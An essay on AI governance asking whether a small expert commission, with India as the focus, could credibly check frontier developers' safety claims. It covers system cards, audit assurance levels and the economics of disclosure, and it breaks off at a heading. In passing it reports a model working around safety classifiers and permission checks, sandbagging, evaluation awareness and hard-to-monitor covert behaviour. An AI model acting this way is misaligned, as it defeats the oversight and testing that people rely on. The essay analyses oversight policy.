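# Can a small expert commission credibly evaluate frontier AI developers' safety claims?

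## Safety claims and the bodies that would judge them

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. They publish safety claims, which are statements that a model, a safeguard or a company practice keeps a stated risk below a stated level. Several governments are now deciding who, if anyone, should check these claims. One candidate is a small expert commission, a public body with roughly three to fifteen appointed experts and a staff of tens or at most a few hundred. India already regulates telecoms in roughly this way. Doubters point out that an AI commission would have to get most of its evidence from the companies it was judging.

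A commission would have to judge claims like one Anthropic made in September 2026. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company judged that Mythos 5.1 cannot stand in for the rare specialists a team would need to design a new chemical or biological weapon. (The two are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users.) To reach this judgement, Anthropic had experts try to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help, then rate that help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the rating for insight equal to a world-leading expert's. Anthropic also gave the model an RNA sequence design task that a partner firm had already given to 57 people. The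 company says it holds its conclusion "with some uncertainty".

To repeat the work, an outsider would need a version of the model without its safeguards, because the ordinary version refuses many of the questions and so looks weaker than it is. They would also need weapons experts willing to take part, and they would need to know what result would have changed the verdict, which is surprisingly hard to find out. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a newsletter commentary on the next model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the newer model had not crossed the same line either, but he still wanted to know what higher number would have counted as crossing it.

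### Four kinds of claim

The weapons judgement is a claim about capability, meaning what a model can or cannot do. Anthropic makes another capability claim about AI research. Its policy sets a threshold for models that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. In September it gave two reasons for thinking Mythos 5.1 fell short: it had seen no sustained doubling of its own pace of progress that it could attribute to AI, and the model was not close to replacing its researchers. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz rejected the November conclusion because METR, an independent organisation that tests frontier models, had just estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3. A commission would have to settle disputes like this one, where the line is a twofold speed-up and the best outside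 estimate is just under it, with a wide margin of error.

Safeguard claims concern the barriers around a model. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that screen exchanges and block dangerous ones, and it reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a technique for getting past the barriers) in Fable 5.1. Outsiders can test this kind of claim more easily than any other, since anyone with an account can attack the public model. But safeguards also have to be switched on, and attacks on the public model would not have revealed an eleven-month lapse that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. The Next Web covered the lapse under the headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

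Developers also make claims about behaviour, meaning what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to do harm. Anthropic reported that monitoring of Mythos 5.1 inside the company had caught it working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. The same monitoring found no sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests, and no long-running deception. This evidence comes from the company's own logs. The card also gives a reason to discount the absence of sandbagging and deception in them, because Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at carrying out covert side tasks without detection. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

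Anthropic sums up its estimate of behavioural risk in a word or two, and the wording has changed. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic (2026) later had to correct its June system card, whose summary gave the risk as "low" where the body had "very low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the company had raised its estimate from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity testing. Readers cannot tell from the change in wording how much the risk grew.

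The fourth kind covers how the company itself manages risk. In April 2026, writing about a model named Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not believe these errors posed significant safety risks "for a model at this capability level", but added that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. The admission is candid, but it is also a safety claim, because the reader has to accept the company's view of which errors matter. Testing the model would not help to check that claim, which would require internal records and conversations with staff.

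### The documents

Developers put most of these claims in a system card, the document they publish with a model to report its tests and known hazards. The cards are long. The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 runs to 319 pages, according to Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The cards are also largely the developers' own work. Anthropic ran most of the September evaluations in-house, and outside evaluators contributed some.

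A risk report is a broader, periodic written argument about the risk from all of a developer's models taken together. Anthropic issues one every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition has 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Much of the news in that edition concerned "Model 2", which was more capable than Mythos 5 and which Anthropic had no plan to release. A commission whose powers began at release would have had no occasion to examine Model 2, although Anthropic's staff could be working with such a model every day.

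Both documents are based on a safety framework, in which a developer sets out in advance which capabilities would worry it and what it would do about them. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. The companies can rewrite these policies, and Anthropic's was on its third version by April 2026. But the law has started to cover them. Anthropic also keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework to show how it meets its legal obligations, and it cites California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act as examples.

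The most demanding document is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The burden of proof is on the system's maker. Anthropic's risk reports have some of this structure. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, breaks down the August report's argument that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely into four sub-claims, each with further claims below. The post also notes that when Anthropic published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 at the UK AI Security Institute. But the reports have no official reader with the power to reject them. Under a true safety case regime, a regulator who finds the argument unconvincing can withhold permission, and the maker has to try again.

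### What India's bodies can compel

A body that checked safety claims would most need the legal powers to demand documents, test models before release, and block releases. The bodies India set up in 2026 have none of these powers.

On 13 April 2026 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) created the AI Governance and Economic Group. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology established AI Governance and Economic Group* (2026) describes it as a high-level inter-ministerial body. It coordinates policy across government, and any power its member ministries have over companies comes from other laws. The same day MeitY announced a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to advise the group, which on paper is the nearest thing India has to an expert commission for AI. The ministry's own Secretary chairs the committee. Tech Observer's *MeitY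 Forms Expert Panel to Guide India's AI Governance Framework* (2026) lists two academics as members, B. Ravindran of IIT Madras and Rajat Moona of IIT Gandhinagar, alongside representatives of three industry associations, so industry holds half of the six listed seats. The committee briefs the group on new capabilities, risks and gaps in regulation. Its role is only advisory, and its terms of reference don't include examining a particular company's model.

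The IndiaAI Safety Institute has the most technical remit of the three. Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), the government's February summary of its approach, makes it responsible for research, draft standards, testing methods and technical guidance for regulators and industry. It could test anything on public sale and any model a developer chose to hand over, but it could not require further access. The guidelines acknowledge that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability" and that regulators need to see into companies' practices. They also list "innovation over restraint" among their seven principles.

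In December 2025 Bharti Pardhi, a member of parliament from the governing party, introduced a private member's bill that would go a little further, the Artificial Intelligence (Ethics and Accountability) Bill. The government would appoint an ethics committee from academia, industry, civil society and government to draw up guidelines, monitor compliance and review misuse. Developers would have to disclose a system's purpose, limits and data sources, and anyone wanting to use AI for surveillance would need the committee's approval first. The bill has no general scheme for testing models before release. It is unlikely to pass, since Parliament last passed a private member's bill in 1970.

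The government's own plans are further from a draft law but more likely to matter. As late as December 2025 it preferred to rely on existing law, according to Nadkarni's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026). In July 2026 the IT ministry's Secretary, S. Krishnan, told reporters that the time had probably come for separate legislation, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). On 8 October the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. He said it would focus on safety, but that he expected industry to take the primary responsibility for tackling AI's risks, according to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). The paper had still not appeared on 6 December, and the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan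 Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). So nobody outside the government yet knows whether India will propose a commission, or what powers one would have.

### Powers elsewhere

The UK AI Security Institute does the kind of technical work a commission would need, and Anthropic's November system card has a section on the institute's tests. But the institute, which is part of a government department, has no statutory basis. It tests models before release when developers agree, and it cannot demand documents or block anything. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, likewise relies on voluntary agreements.

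Someone who cannot compel a developer to answer questions may not get full answers. In August 2026 US Representative Greg Casar led a demand that Anthropic explain a set of security incidents involving its models. The company replied two weeks later. A follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office (2026) lists the questions Anthropic had not fully answered, including which models and what period its review of 141,006 test runs had covered, and whether the three incidents it found were the only ones. The Center could not have forced answers to these basic questions either.

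The US government can also sometimes block a model through export controls, which come from trade law and do not require anyone to evaluate a safety claim. According to Bike4Mind's archive page, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stopped on 12 June 2026, three days after their launch, following an export-control directive.

The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, the power to demand documents and information from the maker of a general-purpose model. If these are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself, with access that may extend to source code. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can impose fines. These enforcement powers date from August 2026. The Act does not require the Office's approval before a release, so the Office can mostly block a model only after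 it is released. A scientific panel of up to sixty independent experts advises the Office. The panel can issue a formal alert that a model may pose a systemic risk, and the Office can open an evaluation in response. The panel cannot give orders, but it is probably the closest thing now in force to an expert commission whose opinion has legal consequences.

Three American proposals would go beyond this in places. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in Transformer in December 2026, compares them. All three would put a regulator inside the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and allow the government to block a dangerous model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the strictest about timing, since a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, which seems to leave open what an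 evaluator would measure a model against. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside the companies. This looks like the strongest provision of the three for access to records, because people working in the building can see things an outsider would not know to request. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take eighteen months to start. Congress has passed none of the three bills.

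### The difficulty for India

India could copy any of these laws, but the leading frontier developers are American, with Chinese developers some months behind. Their staff, internal records and unreleased models are mostly outside Indian jurisdiction. If an Indian commission ordered an American company to produce its test logs and the company declined, the commission would have no premises to search and perhaps few assets to seize.

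The EU has the same problem and has partly dealt with it by making access to its market conditional on legal duties. Anthropic, for instance, names an Irish subsidiary as the provider of its models in Europe, so there is a local company to hold responsible. India also has a very large market and has used it as leverage over other technology firms. Nadkarni describes the ministry's notices to WhatsApp over a planned username feature, which led people to ask whether India was in effect approving products before launch. The ministry's leverage came from safe harbour, the rule that shields a platform from liability for what its users post. The law is unsettled on whether AI chatbots qualify, and a minister told Parliament this summer that it depends on the service.

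Threatening to withhold market access is an unreliable way to get evidence from developers. India can threaten to block a model, and a company that values its Indian users may hand over documents to avoid that. If the company refuses and India follows through, Indian users lose the model and the commission still has no evidence. The threat also has little force over a model like Model 2, which nobody in India can buy. Even if the commission got the documents, it would have a few hundred people at most to make sense of them. The companies wrote the tests and ran most of them.

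## What makes an evaluation credible

An evaluation is credible if an informed outsider has good reason to believe it. The outsider might be a technology journalist, a hospital manager deciding whether to buy a model, or an opposition MP. She knows the field well enough to ask sensible questions, but she cannot look inside the company or redo the work, so she mostly has to judge the evaluator.

A credible evaluation has five conditions: competence, access, independence, power to act on the result, and published reasons. Each one answers a doubt an outsider could have. Suppose an Indian commission announced that it agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 could not stand in for a weapons specialist. The commissioners may not have understood the tests, may have seen only what the company chose to show them, or may have had something to gain by agreeing. If they had no power to act on a bad result,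 the company had little reason to take their questions seriously. And if they published a verdict without an argument, an outsider could not rule out any of these problems.

### The five conditions

The commission would need expertise beyond AI. To judge the weapons claim, it would need someone who can tell whether a test on pathogens measures the ability to build a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, gives nearly the same example of what an outside reviewer should check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside checks on developers, calls for deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, plus specialists for subjects like biological weapons. It would let a lead auditor hire subcontractors to fill the gaps, as long as the lead takes responsibility for the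 whole audit.

Access is what an evaluator may see and do. With black-box access she can only send the model questions and read the answers, while white-box access also lets her inspect the model's internal workings. Access to company records and interviews with staff is separate from both. How much access she needs depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three kinds of audit, varying how far into the model the auditor could see, the number of questions allowed, and the size of the detection program the auditor could train. Extra questions and computing power helped more than deeper access in estimating whether a model treated two groups differently, but access was decisive in catching a developer who passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. The first two simulations used small models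 that the researchers had trained themselves, and the third, on detecting lies, used four openly available language models, so the numbers may not carry over to a frontier model. Still, an evaluator who cannot get one resource can sometimes make up for it with another.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a reason for evaluators to want more access. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, warns that a model capable of both deception and evaluation awareness could appear benign in tests and behave differently in use. It therefore wants outside evaluators to have white-box access. An evaluator who gets too little access should say so. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes "Inadequate access to perform the evaluation" as a rating on its four-point scale, and one such rating at any stage of a system's life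 lowers the overall rating to the same level.

An evaluator's independence depends on what it stands to gain or lose by the verdict. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no direct equity in the company they audit, and payment not to depend on the findings. They admit that these rules aren't enough, because an auditor may still worry about getting the next contract. A publicly funded commission would not have that worry, but it could still want to please a minister.

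Unlike the other criteria, power to act isn't necessary for credibility, since people can believe an evaluator who has none. METR cannot block anything, yet people take its findings seriously. The usual argument for power is about usefulness. As the Torchbearer Community, an AI policy newsletter, summarises it, even perfectly trustworthy warnings matter only if someone has to act on them. But power also affects credibility. A company that needs the commission's approval will answer follow-up questions, whereas Anthropic could leave some of Rep. Casar's unanswered. And if the commission could have stopped a release, outsiders can infer something about its conclusions from the model being on sale.

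When evaluators publish their reasons, other people can check their work. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI safety institute asks evaluators to disclose enough for others to assess the quality and limits of the work and, where feasible, to replicate it. Governments don't always want to be this open. The White House declined to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing scheme, despite an agreement with the nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

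According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a good test of bioweapons design should not be published. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests a sensible compromise. The developer gets a narrow right to redact sensitive material, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and states whether the redactions matter to the conclusions.

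### Being believed and being right

A credible evaluation can still be wrong. A capable and independent commission could spend three months on a model, find nothing alarming, publish its reasons, and learn a month later that a cleverer way of prompting brings out a dangerous ability. The outsider was still right to believe the commission at the time. A commission that approved every model without looking would probably have been right about most of them so far, but its approvals would be no evidence of safety, because it would have approved a dangerous model just as readily. So the outsider should ask whether the commission would have reached a different verdict if the developer's safety claim had been false.

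People also confuse independence with neutrality, which is about the opinions an evaluator brings to the work. An engineer with no view on AI risk and a million dollars of OpenAI shares would be neutral but not independent. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe. That complaint is mainly about neutrality. Brundage's institute, AVERI, which campaigns for independent audits, is harder to classify. The Decoder reported that it has taken donations from employees of leading AI companies, but Brundage described the donors as people who want more accountability, so their sympathies probably run against their employers' interests.

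Financial conflicts and strong opinions also need different remedies. A commission can require members to sell their shares and wait a year or two before working for a developer. It can't make them give up their opinions, and experts with no opinions about AI would be hard to find, so it can appoint people who disagree with each other. It can also write down before a test what result would count as failure. Brundage and colleagues recommend this practice, which they call pre-registration, and Mowshowitz asked for much the same thing on the weapons threshold.

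### Testing, verifying, auditing and certifying

Testing a model means measuring what it does, as Anthropic did in its weapons exercises and RNA design task. An outside tester needs access to the model, a good set of questions, and people who can mark the answers.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what the company is claiming, what it tested, and what evidence there is that the test supports the claim. For the weapons claim, a verifier would look hardest at whether the experts' ratings support the conclusion that the model cannot replace a specialist.

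An evaluator might not have to run the model. The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways to confirm a developer's work: rerun the tests, review their design, or follow the whole argument from the evidence to the conclusion. Rerunning the tests takes the most time and computing power. The Forum concedes that reviewing the argument relies on documents that describe what a company intended to do, which may differ from what it did.

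Auditing a company means examining the whole organisation, including its records, security and decision-making. Brundage and colleagues want this because an evaluator who examines only the flagship product might correctly find it under good control while the company runs something riskier elsewhere. She could miss a system like Anthropic's unreleased Model 2.

Certifying a product means declaring that it meets a standard, often as a condition of sale. The EU's AI Act provides for a "conformity assessment" of AI systems in high-risk uses such as underwriting loans, as Fortune (2026) reported. Certifiers need an agreed standard, and Brundage and colleagues say that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed one exists yet for frontier AI. They also want any certificate to lapse when its assumptions stop holding, because developers keep changing their models. A commission therefore could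 not credibly certify frontier models today. It could more realistically verify specific claims and audit the company practices behind them.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit can justify. At higher levels, the auditor takes less of the company's account on trust.

| Level | Time | Access | What it could catch | What it would miss |
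|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of model internals; samples of training and test logs; full safety cases; interviews across departments | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
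| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full internals of all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; short-notice inspections; several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

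An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but still assumes the company isn't actively deceiving her. Only audits at the top two levels address what Brundage calls the "Volkswagen problem" (Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*). Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test.

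Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit about $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. A commission that audited five developers once a year at AAL-2 would therefore spend about $5 million or more annually. Most governments could find that money, but finding the auditors would be harder.

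In January 2026 the same authors placed the best current practice at AAL-1, and they counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits to reach it. Three of the authors work at METR, though AAL-1 is the lowest level. Most evaluators fell well short of it because they had the same access as ordinary users. The authors recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which they thought would be feasible by mid-2026.

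Practice has advanced since then, though probably not by a full level. Charnock and colleagues describe two reviews that outsiders carried out inside companies in 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. METR and the research group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating a security incident. Reviewers who can sit with staff and read internal material have some of the access that AAL-2 calls for, but an AAL-2 review takes months and covers the company's practices more broadly than these did.

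Anthropic has since promised an ongoing arrangement, and in September it named Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, as its first embedded evaluator, according to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. That could solve the problem of time, but it would not settle whether the evaluator is independent, since Anthropic chose it.

### Three imagined commissions

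If a commission of Nobel and Turing laureates could see only a developer's published system card, its rejection of a safety claim would be worth much more than its approval. The laureates could notice when a conclusion doesn't follow from the reported results, and outsiders should take a rejection seriously if it rests on the company's own account of the evidence. Approval would mean only that the claim holds up if the card is accurate and leaves out nothing important, and outsiders would still not know whether those conditions hold. The laureates' fame might even do harm by making a conditional approval look like a full one.

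A team of experienced auditors with access to every log and member of staff would still lack competence if none of them understood machine learning or biology. They could establish whether the right people signed off on a release and whether the filters were running on a given date, so their verdict on claims about how the company manages risk could be valuable. But they could not judge whether the weapons test was hard enough. They would have to rely on Anthropic's scientists to explain it, so their assessment of the model's dangers would in effect be Anthropic's own.

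A commission can have the skill and access it needs but lack independence, for example if the ministry that promotes the AI industry appoints its members and can decline to reappoint them. Their verdicts might all be correct, but an outsider could not tell whether they approved a developer's claims sincerely or to keep their positions. She would have good reason to believe their criticism of a developer, because they would be risking their positions by making it.

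This last commission is the easiest to imagine in practice. The Secretary of India's IT ministry already chairs the country's advisory committee on AI. In the United States, officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Legislators could solve much of the problem with fixed terms, a protected budget and a duty to publish reasons. These measures cost very little, but a ministry might not want to give up control.

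### The dependence argument

Sceptics think that a small commission would lack both competence and access, whatever the law said about its independence. Their case, which can be called the dependence argument, has four premises:

1. Judging a safety claim takes nearly as much skill and information as producing it.
2. A small commission cannot hire that skill.
3. It cannot borrow the skill from anyone independent of the developers.
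4. It gets its information only from the developer, on the developer's terms.

The sceptics conclude that the commission's verdict rests on the developer's word, so the outsider might as well read the system card herself.

The four premises make two separate arguments. If the first three are true, the commission is like the auditors with no technical skill, and even full access won't make it credible. If the fourth is true, it is like the laureates, however brilliant its staff. Anyone defending a small commission therefore has to refute the fourth premise and at least one of the other three.

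The first premise, about skill and information, sounds plausible for the weapons exercise, where judging a chemist's attack plan takes another good chemist. But a mathematician can often find the hole in a proof that she could not have written. The premise would be doubtful if small teams with only part of a developer's information had repeatedly found serious errors in its safety claims. Results like those of Goyal and colleagues would also count against it if they held for frontier models. But finding one error is easier than establishing that there are none, so a full refutation would also need cases in which a small team approved a claim and later events confirmed it.

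Brundage and colleagues partly agree with the sceptics about hiring. They say that most governments have persistent trouble building and keeping this kind of expertise, and they would rather have private firms do most of the auditing under public supervision. A public body with at most a few hundred staff would be good evidence against the sceptics' premise if it had recruited such people and kept them for years, but not if it had only made a few famous appointments that lasted a year. The number of specialists a typical judgement needs also matters, because six excellent people are much easier to hire and keep than sixty.

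The Frontier Model Forum says that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, which gives the premise about borrowing some support. The independence of those few is also in dispute. According to Stan, Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that new firms need its approval for their reports until they know its models better. The premise would fail if even one skilled assessor had enough capacity and no developer controlled its income or access. It would also fail if a skilled foreign regulator were willing to share its evidence as well as its conclusions.

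The last premise contains two claims, one about where the information comes from and one about who sets the terms. The OpenAI review fits both. As Goyal and colleagues describe it, three researchers worked for six days in the company's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Evidence that users, former employees, security researchers or other companies had exposed false safety claims would weaken the claim about sources. The claim about terms would be false if a regulator had the legal power to choose which records it saw and to punish false answers, and had used both powers. Tax inspectors get much of their information from the taxpayer, but few people would say that an audit rests on the taxpayer's word, because the inspector chooses which receipts to examine and lying to her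 is a crime.

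## What the developer knows and the commission does not

Everyone in the dispute over a small commission agrees that developers know more about their models than outsiders do, which economists call information asymmetry. Whether the commission must take a developer's word depends on why it lacks the information. For example, the right to search a company's files could help inspectors find a test result the company had hidden, but it would not help if the company had never run the test.

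*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung et al., 2024) lists what a developer could report to a government, including current and planned training runs, safety test results, near misses, and times when the company's own review procedures failed. Three of the paper's ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, so they had some idea of what records a developer keeps. The list is useful, but it mostly covers things a developer already knows.

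### Four reasons for the gap

Some facts are missing because the developer hides them. For example, a developer might try twenty ways of getting a model to help make a poison, find that one works, and report only the other nineteen. This problem is more legal than scientific. If the commission can demand every result and prosecute the developer for leaving one out, it has a fair chance of learning about the missing one, since somebody ran the test and probably recorded it.

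A firm can also promise effort it doesn't make, which economists call moral hazard. A developer might say that its staff review the logs of its AI agents every week when they only skim them, and no hidden document would prove it. Employers often deal with this problem by paying for results. Milgrom (1981) showed in *Good News and Bad News* that it makes sense for pay to rise with profit only if higher profits are evidence of greater effort.

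Safety records are poor evidence of effort, because disasters are rare even at careless firms. Suppose a careful developer has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster in any year, and a careless one has a one in 100 chance. After ten years, the careful developer has a 99% chance of a clean record and the careless one has a 90% chance. A period without failure is good news about a system in Milgrom's sense, but here it barely helps distinguish the two developers. To judge a developer's effort, a commission would have to observe its work directly.

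A company can disclose everything and still leave the regulator uninformed. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how one side can gain control of a regulator's decision by sending far more information than it needs to make its point. Its main example is the US Environmental Protection Agency, which by law must consider everything that interested parties submit when it writes a rule, with no limit on how much they submit. The side with the most lawyers and scientists can wear out the agency's staff instead of persuading them.

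Wagner calls this information capture. The older idea, regulatory capture, is that a regulator comes to serve or think like the industry it oversees, which usually requires weak or sympathetic officials. Information capture can happen even when officials are determined to resist it, and even when nobody intends it. The 319-page system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 may be an honest attempt at openness, but a commission with two biologists could still miss its most important paragraph. Wagner blames the law for not making the sender filter the material first. A commission could impose a filter fairly easily, for example by limiting the length of a submission and asking for the worst results at the front.

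Finally, the developer itself may not know what its model can do. Kolt and colleagues note that frontier systems often have unpredictable capabilities, and a model that recognizes it is being evaluated can mislead its developer as easily as a regulator. Strictly speaking, there is then no asymmetry because both sides are ignorant, but the developer is much better placed to find out. More documents would not help the commission, which would have to order new tests or run them itself.

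### How silence can give a firm away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives regulators a reason to worry less about hidden facts. In its example, a seller has a closed box that can hold up to a hundred apples, and only he knows how many are inside. He can say as little as he likes, but he can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards and hold him to his word. If he promises at least six, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If he says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller expects this, so he states the true number.

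Milgrom proved much the same result for what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party supplies evidence to a decision-maker. One of his examples was a regulated firm trying to influence a regulator. The regulator does best to be extremely sceptical and assume that any evidence the firm withholds is very unfavourable. The firm's best reply is to disclose everything.

Suppose five AI developers have each run the same safety test. Their risk scores are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, where a higher score means more danger. Outsiders know that these are the five scores but not which developer has which. Each developer can publish its score or stay silent, but it can't publish a false one. Outsiders assume that a silent developer has the average score of all those still silent.

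| Scores still unpublished | What outsiders assume about a silent developer | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 10 and 30 |
| 50, 70, 90 | 70 | 50 |
| 70, 90 | 80 | 70 |
| 90 | 90 | Nobody |

At the start, the two safest developers look worse than they are, so they publish. The average for the others then rises to 70, so the developer with 50 publishes too, and so on down the table. In the end only the worst developer stays silent, and outsiders can work out its score anyway. This happens with any set of scores, because the safest member of a silent group always scores below the group's average unless all the scores are equal. The developers don't have to take turns, because each can work through the table on the first day.

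If real developers behaved like the sellers in Grossman's model, a commission would hardly need the power to demand documents. It would need a law against lying and a willingness to assume the worst about anything a developer left out. Grossman asked whether laws that force sellers to disclose add anything to laws against fraud, and in his model, where checking costs nothing, they don't.

### Where the argument fails

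Both proofs assume that a lie will be discovered. If it won't be, the developer with a score of 90 can publish a 10, and so can everybody else. Outsiders then learn nothing from the published numbers and go back to assuming 50 for all five. The developer that really scored 10 loses most from this and would benefit from a commission that could check the scores.

Grossman's example of a statement nobody can check is a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because he hasn't said what "best" means. Some safety claims have the same problem. An outsider with enough access could confirm a model's score on Anthropic's RNA design task, but it is much less clear how she would confirm that the risk of a catastrophe is "very low".

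Grossman suggests that when buyers can't check a product's quality, sellers can guarantee it against breakdown. Anyone can see whether a car has broken down, and a seller who won't offer a full guarantee reveals that his car is unreliable. But guarantees are least useful for the risks a commission would care about most. If a model helped somebody start an epidemic, the damages would be far more than the developer could pay, and it might be impossible to prove which model had helped.

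Silence is also weaker evidence of a bad result when a firm might have nothing to report. Milgrom's proof requires that the buyer can verify the claim "I have reported everything I know", and he left the case where the buyer can't for others to explore. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye worked it out in 1985. Suppose each of the five developers has an even chance of never having run the test. Developers that have run it and scored 10, 30 or 50 still publish, but those with 70 or 90 now keep quiet and pass for untested.

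Half of all developers are untested, with an average score of 50, and another fifth are hiding a score of 70 or 90, with an average of 80. Outsiders should estimate a silent developer's score at (0.5 × 50 + 0.2 × 80) ÷ 0.7, or about 59. So they treat the most dangerous developer as only slightly worse than average.

The problem is probably worse in practice than in the example, which assumes that developers skip tests for reasons unrelated to the likely result. A developer that expects a bad score has a reason not to run the test, especially if the law requires it to report any result. A commission can remove that option by making the test compulsory.

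Firms also have good reasons for some secrecy, such as protecting weapons tests and trade secrets. Robert Verrecchia, another accounting scholar, showed in 1983 that the process can stop partway if publishing harms the firm. Suppose publishing hurts a developer as much as 15 extra points of risk would. The developers with 10, 30 and 50 points still publish. For the developer with 70, publishing would be as bad as having outsiders think it had 85. If it stays silent, they assume 80. So it stays silent, as does the developer with 90, and outsiders can't tell the two apart.

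A developer can show a commission a result without publishing it, which gives the commission an advantage over the public. Kolt and colleagues propose this kind of selective disclosure. Only governments would receive details of how a developer trains its models, but information about risks and safeguards would also go to other developers and independent experts. If a commission can keep secrets, a developer loses little by telling it the truth, so a refusal becomes suspicious again. The redactions in AI companies' public reports would also matter less if the commission had read the originals.

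Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the evidence. The seller shows him the most favourable pieces, and the buyer can protect himself only by assuming that the rest are no better than the worst piece he has seen. Suppose a developer has run twenty tests and a commission has time to study five. If the developer picks them, a model that did well on only five tests looks the same as a model that did well on all twenty. If the commission picks them at random, the chance that it picks exactly the five tests the weaker model did well on is one in 15,504. Random selection requires no extra reading, but the commission needs a complete list of the tests.

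### Drug approvals

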